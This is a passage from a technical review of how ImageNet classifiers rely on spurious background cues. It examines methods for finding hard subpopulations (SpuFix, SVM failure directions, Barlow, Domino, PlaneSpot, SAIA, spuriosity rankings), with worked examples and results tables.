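The way the team chose the photographs makes the ranking of architectures doubtful. A photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of the four networks used for selection had mislabelled it, so the dataset overrepresents those networks' mistakes. Similar networks may make many of the same mistakes. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scored 0.802, and the versions of EfficientNet-B5 trained only on ImageNet-1k scored about 0.83. ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which were not used in the selection, scored 0.85 despite being less accurate. The gain from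 ImageNet-21k is more trustworthy because it also appears when the architecture stays the same.

Results were very poor on some of the 100 classes, which the averages do not show. Even after training on ImageNet-21k, networks with the usual 1,000 outputs had AUCs as low as 0.5 on classes such as bakery, flagpole, wing and pole.

In *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report a more direct measure for six of the classes: the share of photographs showing the cue without the class object that receive the wrong label. The two ordinary ResNet-50s differ only in their weights, which come from an older and a newer release.

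| Missing object | ResNet-50, older | ResNet-50, newer | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 60% | 37% | 93% | 33% |
| Freight car | 73% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
| Fireboat | 67% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Gondola | 49% | 73% | 99% | 51% |
| Flagpole | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Koala | 48% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

The newer ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on feeders and flowers but more on graffiti and on the canal scenes associated with gondolas. Every network misclassified the flag images almost every time, but this is the most understandable error in the table, since "flagpole" is probably the closest label available for a photograph of a flag.

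Some of these cues depend on colour as well as on the object. MaungMaung and colleagues changed the colour of a red flower that a classifier had labelled "hummingbird", and the label changed too. But redness was not enough, because giving a backpack the red flower's style did not produce the hummingbird label. They tested only a few images, so the results do not show how often colour determines the label.

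### What the tench entry shows

For tench, Spurious ImageNet has 75 photographs that show the cue, people, but no tench. At least two of the four networks labelled each one "tench". In the earlier test on 40 underwater photographs, a classifier usually recognised the fish without an angler. The two results are compatible because either the fish or people alone can produce the label, just as either a bird or a feeder alone can produce the hummingbird label.

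The photographs in the tench entry come from the top of a ranking by the tench component, so they probably resemble anglers' pictures in pose or setting. They don't show that any portrait would produce a tench prediction. Some of the people might even be holding another kind of fish, since the labelling rule excluded anything with the features of a tench but allowed people to hold other things.

People are also the cue for barracouta, sturgeon and gar, so something else in the picture must determine which of the four labels the classifier predicts. For gar, the labelers described the cue as people in white shirts.

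Singla and Feizi's search had reported no spurious feature for tench, which is another gap in their list.

### SpuFix, a correction without retraining

Once the logit is split into components, a researcher can subtract the unwanted ones. Neuhaus and colleagues call their correction SpuFix. For each spurious component of class k, it removes the contribution if it is positive and leaves it alone otherwise:

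corrected logit = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the spurious components l of class k

In the invented example, the feeder component adds 3 to the score whenever a feeder is present. Removing it lowers the score from 10 to 7 for a bird at a feeder, and from 4 to 1 for a feeder alone, which is below the rival class's score of 3. The score for a bird alone stays at 6. The classifier now gets all three photographs right.

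SpuFix can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, because it removes the context's contribution even when that contribution helps. Suppose a blurred bird at a feeder adds only 1 to the logit. The original total of 5 is higher than the rival class's logit, but the corrected total of 2 is not.

SpuFix also works less well for cues that appear in most of a class's training photographs, because it measures each contribution relative to the class average. If three-quarters of the training photographs had feeders, the average logit would be 9 and the feeder component only +1. SpuFix would then lower the empty feeder's logit from 4 to 3, a tie with the rival. If every training photograph had an equally visible feeder, the feeder would cause no variation for PCA to find.

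Other networks have different features, so the components do not carry over directly. To transfer the correction, the team finds the direction in the new network's weighted features that varies most closely with α_l across the training images of the class. This needs no new labels or retraining.

| Network | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
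| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k only | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B, 21k then 1k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| BEiT-L, 21k then 1k | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

SpuFix helped most in the robust network, where the team had found the components. There it closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score, and the AUC for bookshops, whose cue is a storefront, rose from 0.332 to 0.932. In BEiT-L it closed only 8% of the gap. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet classifier, which is reasonable because it barely reduces accuracy, but most of the problem remains in the best networks.

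Some of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss, since the original network labelled some test images correctly from the surroundings alone, after cropping had removed the object.

These AUCs may overstate how well SpuFix works, because the team used the same α_l to choose the photographs and to define what SpuFix subtracts. To check for this, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 30 more photographs without using any network: ten of bird feeders, ten of buildings by canals and ten of US flags. The robust network labelled six of the feeder photographs "hummingbird", eight of the canal photographs "gondola" and seven of the flag photographs "flagpole". With SpuFix, these counts fell to three, four and zero. The correction therefore also works on independently chosen photographs, at least in that network. However, it does not supply a right answer, as the network now labelled most of those seven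 flags "parachute".

A later method comes close to SpuFix's results with less data. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as many features, with only a few active at a time, to make each one easier to interpret. In a vision transformer, the feature for "freight car" drew on earlier features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature and one spurious feature for each of six other classes. The mean AUC over the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for SpuFix, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. They had identified each feature from a single photograph, whereas SpuFix uses all the training images of the class. But the spurious cues for all seven classes were already known, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would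 find new ones.

### How common are these mistakes?

The 30 independently chosen photographs are better evidence than Spurious ImageNet of how often a co-occurring object alone produces the prediction. The robust network mislabelled 21 of them (70%, 95% interval 51% to 85%). But the three cues were already known to be strong, and this network had the lowest mean AUC of all those tested, so an ordinary network would probably make fewer mistakes.

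Even a reliable error rate for empty feeders would not show how often a user's photographs contain one. The OpenImages search doesn't measure this either. It found 77 photographs that all four networks wrongly labelled "hummingbird", but the team checked only the top of the ranking, so the collection may contain more.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of mistake in *I AM GOING MAD*, using a different method to select photographs. They ran 11 ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 photographs from Flickr. For each pair of classifiers, they picked 30 photographs on which both were at least 80% confident but gave labels with very different meanings. In some of these, classifiers labelled underwater scenes "snorkel", courts "basketball" and toasted bread "toaster", although the object was absent. Wang and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer an object from its surroundings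 when confidence is low, but these predictions had high confidence.

Their search did not depend on a robust network or PCA, so it is useful independent support. It has the opposite bias to Spurious ImageNet, since it misses any photograph that all the classifiers misclassify in the same way. It does not give a rate for ordinary photographs either.

Newer models that answer questions about images make similar errors, even though they can answer "no" instead of having to pick the nearest of 1,000 labels. Hosseini and colleagues tested five of them on several sets of objects, including the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. In pictures without a fire hydrant, Llama 3.2 reported one seven times as often when the picture showed a street scene as when it showed something unrelated. GPT-4o-mini made false reports 26 times as often when a cue was present. These ratios are high partly because false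 reports were rare without the cue, and partly because the method selects the most misleading cue for each object.

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for such errors on a much larger scale. Across 380 kinds of object and three models, they found about 950,000 real images in which a model detected an object that was not there. The images fell into more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures, so the errors are systematic. Because the search targeted failures, it does not show what share of ordinary photographs would cause one.

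## How are hard subpopulations found automatically?

The search behind Spurious ImageNet started from a cue inside the network and found photographs that the network mislabels. A researcher can also start from the mistakes by taking the photographs of a class that a classifier got wrong and looking for a describable property they share. If the classifier's accuracy is low on images of that class with the property, those images are a hard subpopulation.

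Finding a hard subpopulation takes more than listing mistakes. The classifier's accuracy on a random handful of misclassified fish photographs is zero, but those photographs don't help predict which other fish photographs it will miss. Plumb and colleagues looked for patterns by eye on their map of tench photographs, which is practical for one class but not for a thousand.

### Photographs and phrases in one space

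Most of these methods first turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The embedding can come from the classifier's penultimate layer or from a separate network. CLIP is a popular choice because it also embeds text. Training its image and text networks moves each photograph's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A photograph of a fish in a tank therefore ends up near the phrase "a photo of a fish in a tank".

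Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, used CLIP embeddings to look for patterns in a classifier's mistakes. They avoided the classifier's own features because a network that fits its training set perfectly may have memorised the rare examples, so its features for a rare kind of image can differ considerably between training and test. In a trial on photographs of faces, the classifier's own features gave little more than a ranking by its confidence. Features from a different ImageNet network worked almost as well as CLIP's but, unlike CLIP's, can't be compared with phrases.

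### One direction per class

Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, ran it on held-out photographs, and marked each one +1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. For each class they then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary between the two groups in the embedding space. It chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w · x_i + b))

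where x_i is the CLIP embedding of photograph i and y_i is its mark. The first term favours a wide gap between the groups. The second penalises photographs that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the constant C sets the balance. Mistakes are usually the smaller group, so Jain and colleagues weighted the photographs to give both groups equal influence.

Every photograph, including a new one, then has a decision value:

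h(x) = w · x + b

The SVM predicts that the classifier will be right if the decision value is positive and wrong if it is negative. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points in the direction in which the decision value rises fastest. This is the *failure direction* of the class. Photographs far along it are easy for the classifier, and those far in the opposite direction are hard.

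The only information the SVM uses about the classifier is a record of which answers were right, so the method works on any classifier. It can't show how the classifier reached an answer, because it uses nothing from inside the classifier.

### Measuring the strength of a pattern

An SVM can find a boundary even where there is no pattern. The held-out set had roughly 260 photographs per class, while embeddings from this version of CLIP have 512 dimensions. With more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can split the photographs into almost any two groups, even random ones.

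Jain and colleagues therefore measured how well each SVM predicts mistakes on photographs it was not fitted to. In two-fold cross-validation, they fitted the SVM on half of the photographs, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The score is the balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of correct answers it identifies + share of mistakes it identifies)

If a classifier is right 80% of the time, an SVM that always predicts "right" has an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the chance level. The reported score is slightly inflated because it is the best score across the values of C tested.

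They tested the cross-validation score on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, using a deliberately imbalanced training set with more old men than old women and more young women than young men. The score rose as they increased the imbalance. At a ratio of four to one, old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the photographs the SVM flagged as likely mistakes.

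A high score means the mistakes have something in common, but the cause could be a missing cue, a lack of training examples or a poor picture. The score also rose when Jain and colleagues removed most of the training images of one kind of object, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. In another trial, they added noise to half the held-out ImageNet photographs, and the SVMs ranked many of the noisy ones as hard. Some of the tench photographs ranked hardest had no added noise, though, and Jain and colleagues suggest the fish were in strange positions.

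### Turning a direction into a caption

A researcher can find out what a failure direction means by looking at the photographs at its two ends. Because CLIP also embeds text, Jain and colleagues could have a program pick a caption too. Take a reference caption with embedding r, such as "a photo of a fish", and a more specific candidate with embedding c, such as "a photo of a fish underwater". The candidate's score is

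h(ĉ) = w · ĉ + b, where ĉ = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

Subtracting r removes what the two captions share, so the score depends on what "underwater" adds. The candidate with the most negative score describes the hard end of the direction, and the one with the most positive score describes the easy end. The constant b is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

As an invented example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with r = (0.5, 0.5), w = (0.8, −0.6) and b = 0.

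| Caption | Embedding c | c − r | ĉ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish with a person | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.8 |
| A fish underwater | (0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 1) | −0.6 |

"With a person" describes the easy end and "underwater" the hard end. Adding "underwater" moved the embedding half as far as adding "with a person", but dividing each change by its length removes that difference. However, this also gives a phrase that hardly changes the embedding as much weight as one that changes it a lot, even if the small change is mostly noise.

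The captions were usually right when the answer was known. In the trial with the beavers, Jain and colleagues used 20 groups of five kinds of object and made one kind scarce in each group. The caption for the scarce kind ranked as hardest in 16 groups and among the two hardest in 19. By chance, it would have ranked hardest in about four. However, the candidate captions covered only the five kinds in each group, so they always included the right answer.

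### Red wolves and tench

On ImageNet, Jain and colleagues found a direction for the red wolf class that separated the animals by coat colour, which they describe as over-reliance on colour. Their direction for the tench class separated photographs by whether a person was holding the fish, which they describe as sensitivity to a co-occurring object.

To check that such captions describe real weaknesses, they used test photographs that had played no part in choosing the captions. For each class, they ranked these photographs by closeness to the hard caption and again by closeness to the easy one. On average, the classifier was clearly less accurate on those nearest the hard caption. This is better evidence than the fit of the SVM because it uses new photographs, but an average over many classes can't confirm the result for any particular one. The test set has only 50 photographs per class,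 so if a researcher compares the ten nearest to each caption, one changed prediction moves a group's accuracy by ten points.

Jain and colleagues also used the captions they had found with the ResNet-18 to sort the test photographs for a ResNet-50 and for ViT-B, a vision transformer. Both networks were less accurate on the photographs near the hard captions, and the accuracy gaps were almost as large as those for captions found separately for each network. The weaknesses are therefore not specific to a single training run. The networks could share a bias because they learned from the same kind of photographs, but they could also all do worse on the photographs near the hard captions if those were blurrier or showed smaller animals.

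The lower accuracy on greyish red wolves may have another explanation. ImageNet has classes for the coyote and the timber wolf, and a greyish red wolf looks much like either. Some of these photographs may actually show coyotes, since wildlife experts rejected about one in eight of ImageNet's labels for wild animals. Even a classifier that uses coat colour sensibly would do worse on greyish red wolves than on reddish ones. To show over-reliance, a researcher would have to change only the colour of the coat.

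### The phrases on offer

The program could pick only from captions that Jain and colleagues had supplied. They sorted the 1,000 classes into 37 groups and wrote a few phrases for each group. They also gave every group the phrases "inside" and "outside", along with five plain background colours.

| Group | Phrases specific to the group |
|---|---|
| Fish | in a tank, with a person, underwater |
| Canines | with a person, in a house, on the ground, in the forest, in the grass |
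| Birds | in the air, on the ground, in a cage, in the grass, flying, perched |
| Fruit | with a person, on a tree, on a table, in the grass, on the ground |

The captions for fish had only three specific phrases to draw on, one of which was "with a person". None mentioned a net, a fishing rod or a fish lying on grass, so "with a person" may just be the closest available description of a caught fish out of the water. No hummingbird caption could mention a feeder, even if feeders explained every mistake. The captions also used group names instead of class names, such as "fish" for "tench", because CLIP may not represent rare names well.

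The photographs at the two ends of a direction don't have this limitation, because the SVM ranks them without captions. They are better evidence of what the direction means, but they require human interpretation, which the captions were meant to make unnecessary.

The choice of classifier matters too. Jain and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 on 40% of ImageNet's training photographs, used 20% to find its mistakes, and kept the other 40% for experiments with extra data. With roughly 500 photographs per class, the network saw few unusual examples, and some of its weaknesses might disappear with the full training set. They repeated the analysis with a network trained on 80% of the photographs and reported similar results on average, but individual classes could still differ. The classifier in the 40-photograph check on tench had standard training, and it recognised fish in nets about as well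 as fish in people's hands.

### Decision trees and the pink hog

Barlow, an older method from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), describes hard groups with simple rules instead of a direction. The rules use neural features from an adversarially robust ResNet-50. For each class, Barlow picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the tested classifier is right. It then builds a small decision tree that splits the images by whether a feature is above or below some value.

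Hogs gave one of the clearest results. A standard ResNet-50 got 33.15% of them wrong. One neural feature responded to a pinkish animal, and among hogs that barely activated it, the error rate was 68.42%. That group contained 78.42% of all the mistakes on hogs. These figures also determine how large the group was:

share of the class = 0.3315 × 0.7842 / 0.6842 ≈ 0.38

The remaining 62% of hogs had 21.58% of the mistakes, which gives an error rate of about 12%. The same calculation works for other classes in which colour, surroundings or a detail of the object marked the hard group.

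| Class | Hard group | Share of class | Error rate in group | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hog | Weak response to a pinkish animal | 38% | 68% | 12% |
| Trench coat | Weak response to a light-coloured coat | 34% | 32% | 4% |
| Titi (a monkey) | Weak response to brown on green | 64% | 52% | 21% |
| Purse | Weak response to a buckle | 47% | 42% | 21% |
| Monastery | Weak response to greenery | 22% | 63% | 32% |
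| Maillot (a swimsuit) | Strong response to water | 42% | 76% | 59% |

Brown and black hogs would fall into the hard group, but so would a pink hog that is mostly hidden behind a fence. ImageNet also has a class for wild boar, which is easier to confuse with a brown hog than with a pink one. As with the red wolf, a large gap in accuracy may arise partly because similar classes are harder to tell apart.

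Singla and colleagues point out that the robust network's features describe the photographs and may not be the features the tested classifier uses. They also took the mistakes from ImageNet's training photographs, because the validation set has too few per class. The 68% is therefore an error rate on hog photographs the classifier was trained on, and it could be different on new ones.

Some of the rules Barlow finds will be due to chance, because it searches 2,048 features for the split that best matches the mistakes. For the standard ResNet-50, a tree with a single split found a group with an error rate at least ten percentage points above the class average, and at least a fifth of the class's mistakes, in 59.6% of classes. With three levels of splits, the share rose to 90.0%. That increase may come from real patterns, chance or both, and testing the rules on new photographs would help distinguish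 them.

### Groups of similar mistakes

The tree and the SVM both divide a class with flat cuts. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, instead looked for clusters, meaning groups of photographs that lie close together in CLIP's embedding space and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. Their method, also called Domino, fits a mixture model. It assumes that each photograph belongs to one of several hidden groups, and it adjusts the groups to make the data as probable as possible. The probability of a photograph with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ is roughly

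Σ_j P(group j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

The term P(z | j) is a Gaussian in the embedding space and favours groups whose members look alike. The other two terms favour groups with uniform labels and uniform predictions, such as photographs without a bird that the classifier labels "bird". Raising γ puts more weight on mistakes and less on appearance. Domino describes a group by subtracting the class's average embedding from the group's and picking the closest match from thousands of phrases.

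Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weak group. The data included ImageNet photographs, portraits, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

It was less successful at finding weaknesses caused by co-occurring objects. When the classifier had learned to rely on a correlated feature in natural images, the much simpler method of sorting images by true and predicted label did better, probably because the type of mistake already reveals the cue. If a classifier relies on sky to detect birds, most of its false alarms will be skies without birds, so collecting the false alarms is enough to isolate the group.

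CLIP's advantage over the classifier's own features also shrank considerably in these cases. A network that relies on a cue must carry information about it, so the cue is likely to show up in its features. Jain and colleagues had found that the classifier's own features were a poor choice, but their evidence came from one dataset and an SVM.

They also compared Domino with their own SVM method on the portraits. Both picked out gender, but Domino's top phrases for one group included the names of Carole Lombard and Tina Turner. Domino picks the phrases nearest the centre of a cluster, and these may describe a few individuals instead of the general trend. Its advantage is that it can return several groups for one class, while the SVM finds a single direction.

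### How well do the methods find known weaknesses?

Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, clusters photographs on a flat map like the one they made for tench. It compresses the classifier's features to two numbers per image, because clusters should be easier to find in two dimensions than in hundreds. It adds the classifier's confidence, with a small weight, as a third number. It then fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters and ranks them by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

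To compare methods fairly, Plumb and colleagues needed classifiers whose weaknesses they knew completely. Their test, SpotCheck, uses generated pictures of simple shapes, and the classifier predicts whether a picture contains a square. They mislabelled the training images for one to three kinds of picture, such as orange striped squares with text on a speckled background, so the classifier learned to fail on almost exactly those pictures. They built 100 such classifiers and let each method propose up to ten weak groups per classifier. A true group counted as found if at least 80% of it was covered by proposals that each drew at least 80% of their images from it.

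They repeated the test on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with classifiers that detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Some planted groups were broad, such as "zebras", and others were narrower, such as "elephants with people". Photographs are harder, so they lowered both thresholds to 50%. They also added Spotlight to the comparison, an earlier method that searches the classifier's features for regions with many errors.

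| Method | SpotCheck: true groups found | SpotCheck: false proposals | COCO: true groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Under the easier rule, even the best method missed about half of the planted groups in real photographs. On COCO, all four methods also did worse on the narrower groups. "Tench underwater" is similarly narrow because it combines an object with a setting. False proposals were rare in SpotCheck, but nobody can count them on COCO, because a classifier trained on photographs also has weaknesses that nobody planted.

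The figures may not apply to natural weaknesses either. Plumb and colleagues used wrong labels to create blindspots because the alternatives were unreliable, but classifiers don't usually acquire blindspots this way. When they instead left a group out of the SpotCheck training images, none of 50 classifiers became significantly worse on it.

### Separate groups merged into one

The methods often failed by merging several weak groups. Plumb and colleagues examined the SpotCheck images in groups that each method missed, and found that between 33% (Spotlight) and 57% (PlaneSpot) of these images were in a proposal that mixed two or more true groups. They also inspected ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases. In eight of them, a person could see that the true groups were separate on the embedding map, but the clustering program had failed to separate them, so the embedding was usually not the cause.

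All four methods found a smaller share of the true groups when a classifier had more of them. In its original paper, Domino was tested mostly on one planted weakness at a time, which probably made the task look easier than it is.

The comparison did not include the failure-direction method, but using a single direction per class makes it hard to avoid merging different failures. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only the most prominent weakness. Suppose a classifier struggles with tench underwater and, for a different reason, with tench in tanks. An SVM has to put both on the same side of one flat boundary, with the caught fish on the other. The easy end would then be labelled "with a person", because most of the caught fish are pictured with one, even if the person made no difference to the classifier. This is one way to reconcile the tench result with the 40-photograph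 check, where only the underwater pictures lowered accuracy.

A proposal can also be too narrow. Plumb and colleagues give an example from the Domino paper, in which the classifier did poorly on people wearing glasses but the method returned pictures of men wearing glasses. A user would wrongly conclude that the classifier is biased by gender.

Automatic methods can exaggerate a weakness because they select images partly for having been misclassified. If a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes the classifier's accuracy on such pictures look like zero. To estimate that accuracy fairly, the researcher has to describe the group in writing and then collect new pictures that fit the description.

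### An agent that runs its own experiments

More recently, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAIA, a program that automates that last step too. In SAIA, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) writes code that generates new pictures or edits existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit, then runs the classifier on them and compares the scores.

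SAIA tests each conclusion it reaches, such as "the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings". A separate copy of the language model describes ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the two sets don't differ enough, SAIA starts another round with the unexpected results as evidence. In the teddy bear case, high scores turned out to go with pictures of a child playing with the bear. Most runs needed two to four rounds.

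Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 specially built models with planted dependences of 18 types, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each combined a ready-made object detector with a second model that checked for the planted cue and lowered the score if it was missing. For example, a bird detector might give its full score only to birds on a beach.

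SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round of self-checking. They were also better than descriptions from three simpler approaches, including ten runs of a similar agent without the self-check. The advantage was moderate. When another language model judged which description was closer to the truth, it preferred SAIA's in about 60% of comparisons for strong dependences, where 50% would mean no difference.

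SAIA had more trouble finding two cues than one, as the clustering methods did. Li and colleagues built five models that needed two cues together, such as a bench being wooden and being on a beach, and SAIA identified both cues in four of them. In five other models, either cue was enough, and SAIA identified both in only one. Li and colleagues think it tends to stop once it finds one cue that works. Cues in ImageNet photographs can also work independently, as when a feeder or a red flower alone supports the label "hummingbird".

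SAIA depends on an image generator that has its own biases. When asked for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always drew a man, which makes it harder to find out whether a tie detector scores higher on men. Li and colleagues therefore checked several findings on real photographs. SAIA had concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector they tested for use in self-driving cars, gives pedestrians higher scores at crosswalks. Real photographs that fitted this description scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.07 for those that didn't. The finding about CLIP's recognition of wine glasses hardly carried over to real photographs, with average scores of 0.21 and 0.20.

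Editing a picture tests a cue more directly than sorting existing mistakes, because the researcher knows what changed, as long as the editing program changed nothing else. This difference determines whether a gap in accuracy proves that a classifier depends on a cue. Li and colleagues did not run SAIA on a standard ImageNet classifier, so it has not yet been used to test the red wolf's coat or the tench's angler.

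## How much accuracy is lost when the usual cue is missing, and is the cue the cause?

A classifier can do badly on photographs without the usual cue and still have a high overall score, because such photographs are rare. Suppose 90% of the photographs in a class show the cue, and a classifier gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the others. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

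Removing the 35-point gap entirely would only raise this to 95%.

ImageNet's validation set is too small to show such a gap reliably in a single class. Only about five of the 50 photographs would lack the cue, and an accuracy of 60% measured on five photographs has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. About a third of the time, the classifier would get at least four of the five right by luck, and the gap would look small or absent. A researcher can collect more photographs, as Plumb and colleagues did for tench, or combine the results for many classes.

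### Sorting photographs by spuriosity

To combine classes, a researcher must find the photographs in each class that lack its usual cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) did this by sorting the photographs. Like Singla and Feizi, it used the neural features of an adversarially robust ResNet-50, but it extended the crowd workers' labelling from 232 classes to all 1,000. The workers judged five features per class, making 5,000 class-feature pairs, and marked 630 of the pairs as spurious, in 357 classes.

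The *spuriosity* of an image is the average, over the spurious features of its class, of how far each feature is above its usual level:

spuriosity(x) = average over spurious features i of (r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

r_i(x) is the activation of feature i, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation over photographs of the class. Dividing by σ_i stops a feature with a large numerical range from dominating the average. For example, one spurious feature for the class "otter" responds to water. If its activation averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented numbers), a photograph of an otter in a river with an activation of 3.0 scores +2, and a photograph of an otter on a path with an activation of 1.0 scores −2.

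Wang and colleagues then subtracted the accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked validation photographs of each class from the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked. They call the difference the *spurious gap*. All 89 models they tested did worse on the low-ranked photographs, with gaps of 10 to 30 percentage points when averaged over the 357 classes.

The comparison leaves out the 30 photographs in the middle of each ranking and covers only classes in which the workers had found a spurious feature, so it doesn't show that classifiers lose 10 to 30 points of their ImageNet accuracy to missing cues.

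More recent models that answer questions about images are also less accurate when the usual cue is missing. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in COCO photographs 88.0% of the time when the most influential cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes and 83% of unusual settings such as a warehouse. As with the tench results, choosing the most influential cue for each object probably overstates the COCO gap somewhat.

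### Do the models share the same weaknesses?

The 89 models, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers, adversarially robust networks and several versions of CLIP, tended to have large gaps in the same classes. The average correlation between two models' class-by-class gaps was 0.69, so one model's gaps account for about half of the variation in the other's. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a model is trained on matters far more for this bias than how it is trained.

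The agreement is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because every model was tested on the same 20 photographs per class. If one of the ten low-ranked photographs is mislabelled and every model gets it wrong for that reason, the gap for that class grows by ten percentage points in every model. The correlation shows that the models tend to get the same photographs wrong, which could be because they learned the same cues or because some of the photographs are poor.

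CLIP's results give some support to the training-data explanation. Zero-shot CLIP chooses the class name that best fits the image, without training on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy gaps were the least similar to those of the other models, and it did better on low-ranked photographs than its accuracy on high-ranked ones would predict. If poor photographs fully explained the gaps, CLIP's should have matched the other models' about as closely as theirs matched one another, despite its different training.

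Wang and colleagues also compared each photograph with an edited copy of itself, which controls for how hard the photograph is to classify. They edited the region that activated a feature by removing its colour, blurring it, or cutting it into patches and rotating them. A ResNet-50 and DeiT lost accuracy on much the same class-feature pairs (r = 0.72). But 87% of the 5,000 pairs involve core features, so most of this agreement may reflect how the two models recognise the objects themselves.

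### Classes in which the cue lowers accuracy

In 15.7% of the 357 classes, the models did worse when the spurious cue was present. The most striking case is "car wheel", whose spurious feature responds to the metal body of a car. Average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photographs that showed the car body most strongly.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between classes. A car body accompanies a car wheel, but it is also a core feature of ImageNet's car classes, and the models presumably predict one of those instead. Such overlaps are common, since 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of another class.

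Many of these answers may correctly describe the photograph. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked photographs contained objects from more than one ImageNet class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. The gap for "car wheel" therefore reflects ImageNet's rule of one label per image as well as any fault in the models. Negative gaps also cancel some of the positive ones in the overall average, so the typical loss in the remaining classes is larger than that average.

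### Labels, size and similar classes

Wrong or incomplete labels cause a large share of accurate classifiers' apparent mistakes. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (*When does dough become a bagel?*, 2022) had a panel of five experts review all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights, made on 20,000 validation images. In 298 cases (44%), the panel judged the prediction correct or unclear, or the original label wrong or problematic.

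The panel sorted the other 378 mistakes by type. Confusions between similar classes made up 64.0%, and 14.3% occurred when the object had no ImageNet class and the model predicted a similar class. The panel attributed 13.8% to spurious correlations and 7.9% to unusual examples of the class.

The 13.8% category covers predictions of something absent from the picture, possibly prompted by the surroundings, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse. It is not the share of errors due to missing cues, because the categories describe the wrong answer and not its cause. If a classifier called a brown hog a wild boar because the usual pink was missing, the error would count as a confusion between similar classes.

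A larger count has the same limitation, because it explicitly leaves out errors caused by the absence of a cue. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a program to sort the errors of 962 models. Missing labels for other objects in the picture explained up to 60% of the errors under the usual scoring. After correcting for this, they found that spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the best models' remaining errors on man-made objects. The program detects a spurious correlation only when the predicted class and a correct class often appear together in ImageNet images, so it would miss a correlation with a bird feeder, which has no ImageNet class. Of the 52 ViT-3B mistakes that the expert panel had attributed to spurious correlations, the program put only seven in that category.

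Even with perfect labels, the object may be smaller in photographs without the cue. Plumb and colleagues raise this concern about a classifier trained on COCO that is worse at recognising cups when there is no dining table. Some of the photographs without a table show cups in sports stadiums, which take up much less of the picture than cups on a table. A cup 30 pixels wide in a photograph 640 pixels wide shrinks to about 10 pixels when the photograph is resized to 224. The classifier may depend on the table, or the cup may be too small to detect, and it is impossible to tell which from these photographs. The same concern applies to ties in pictures of buses, where the tie often belongs to the driver.

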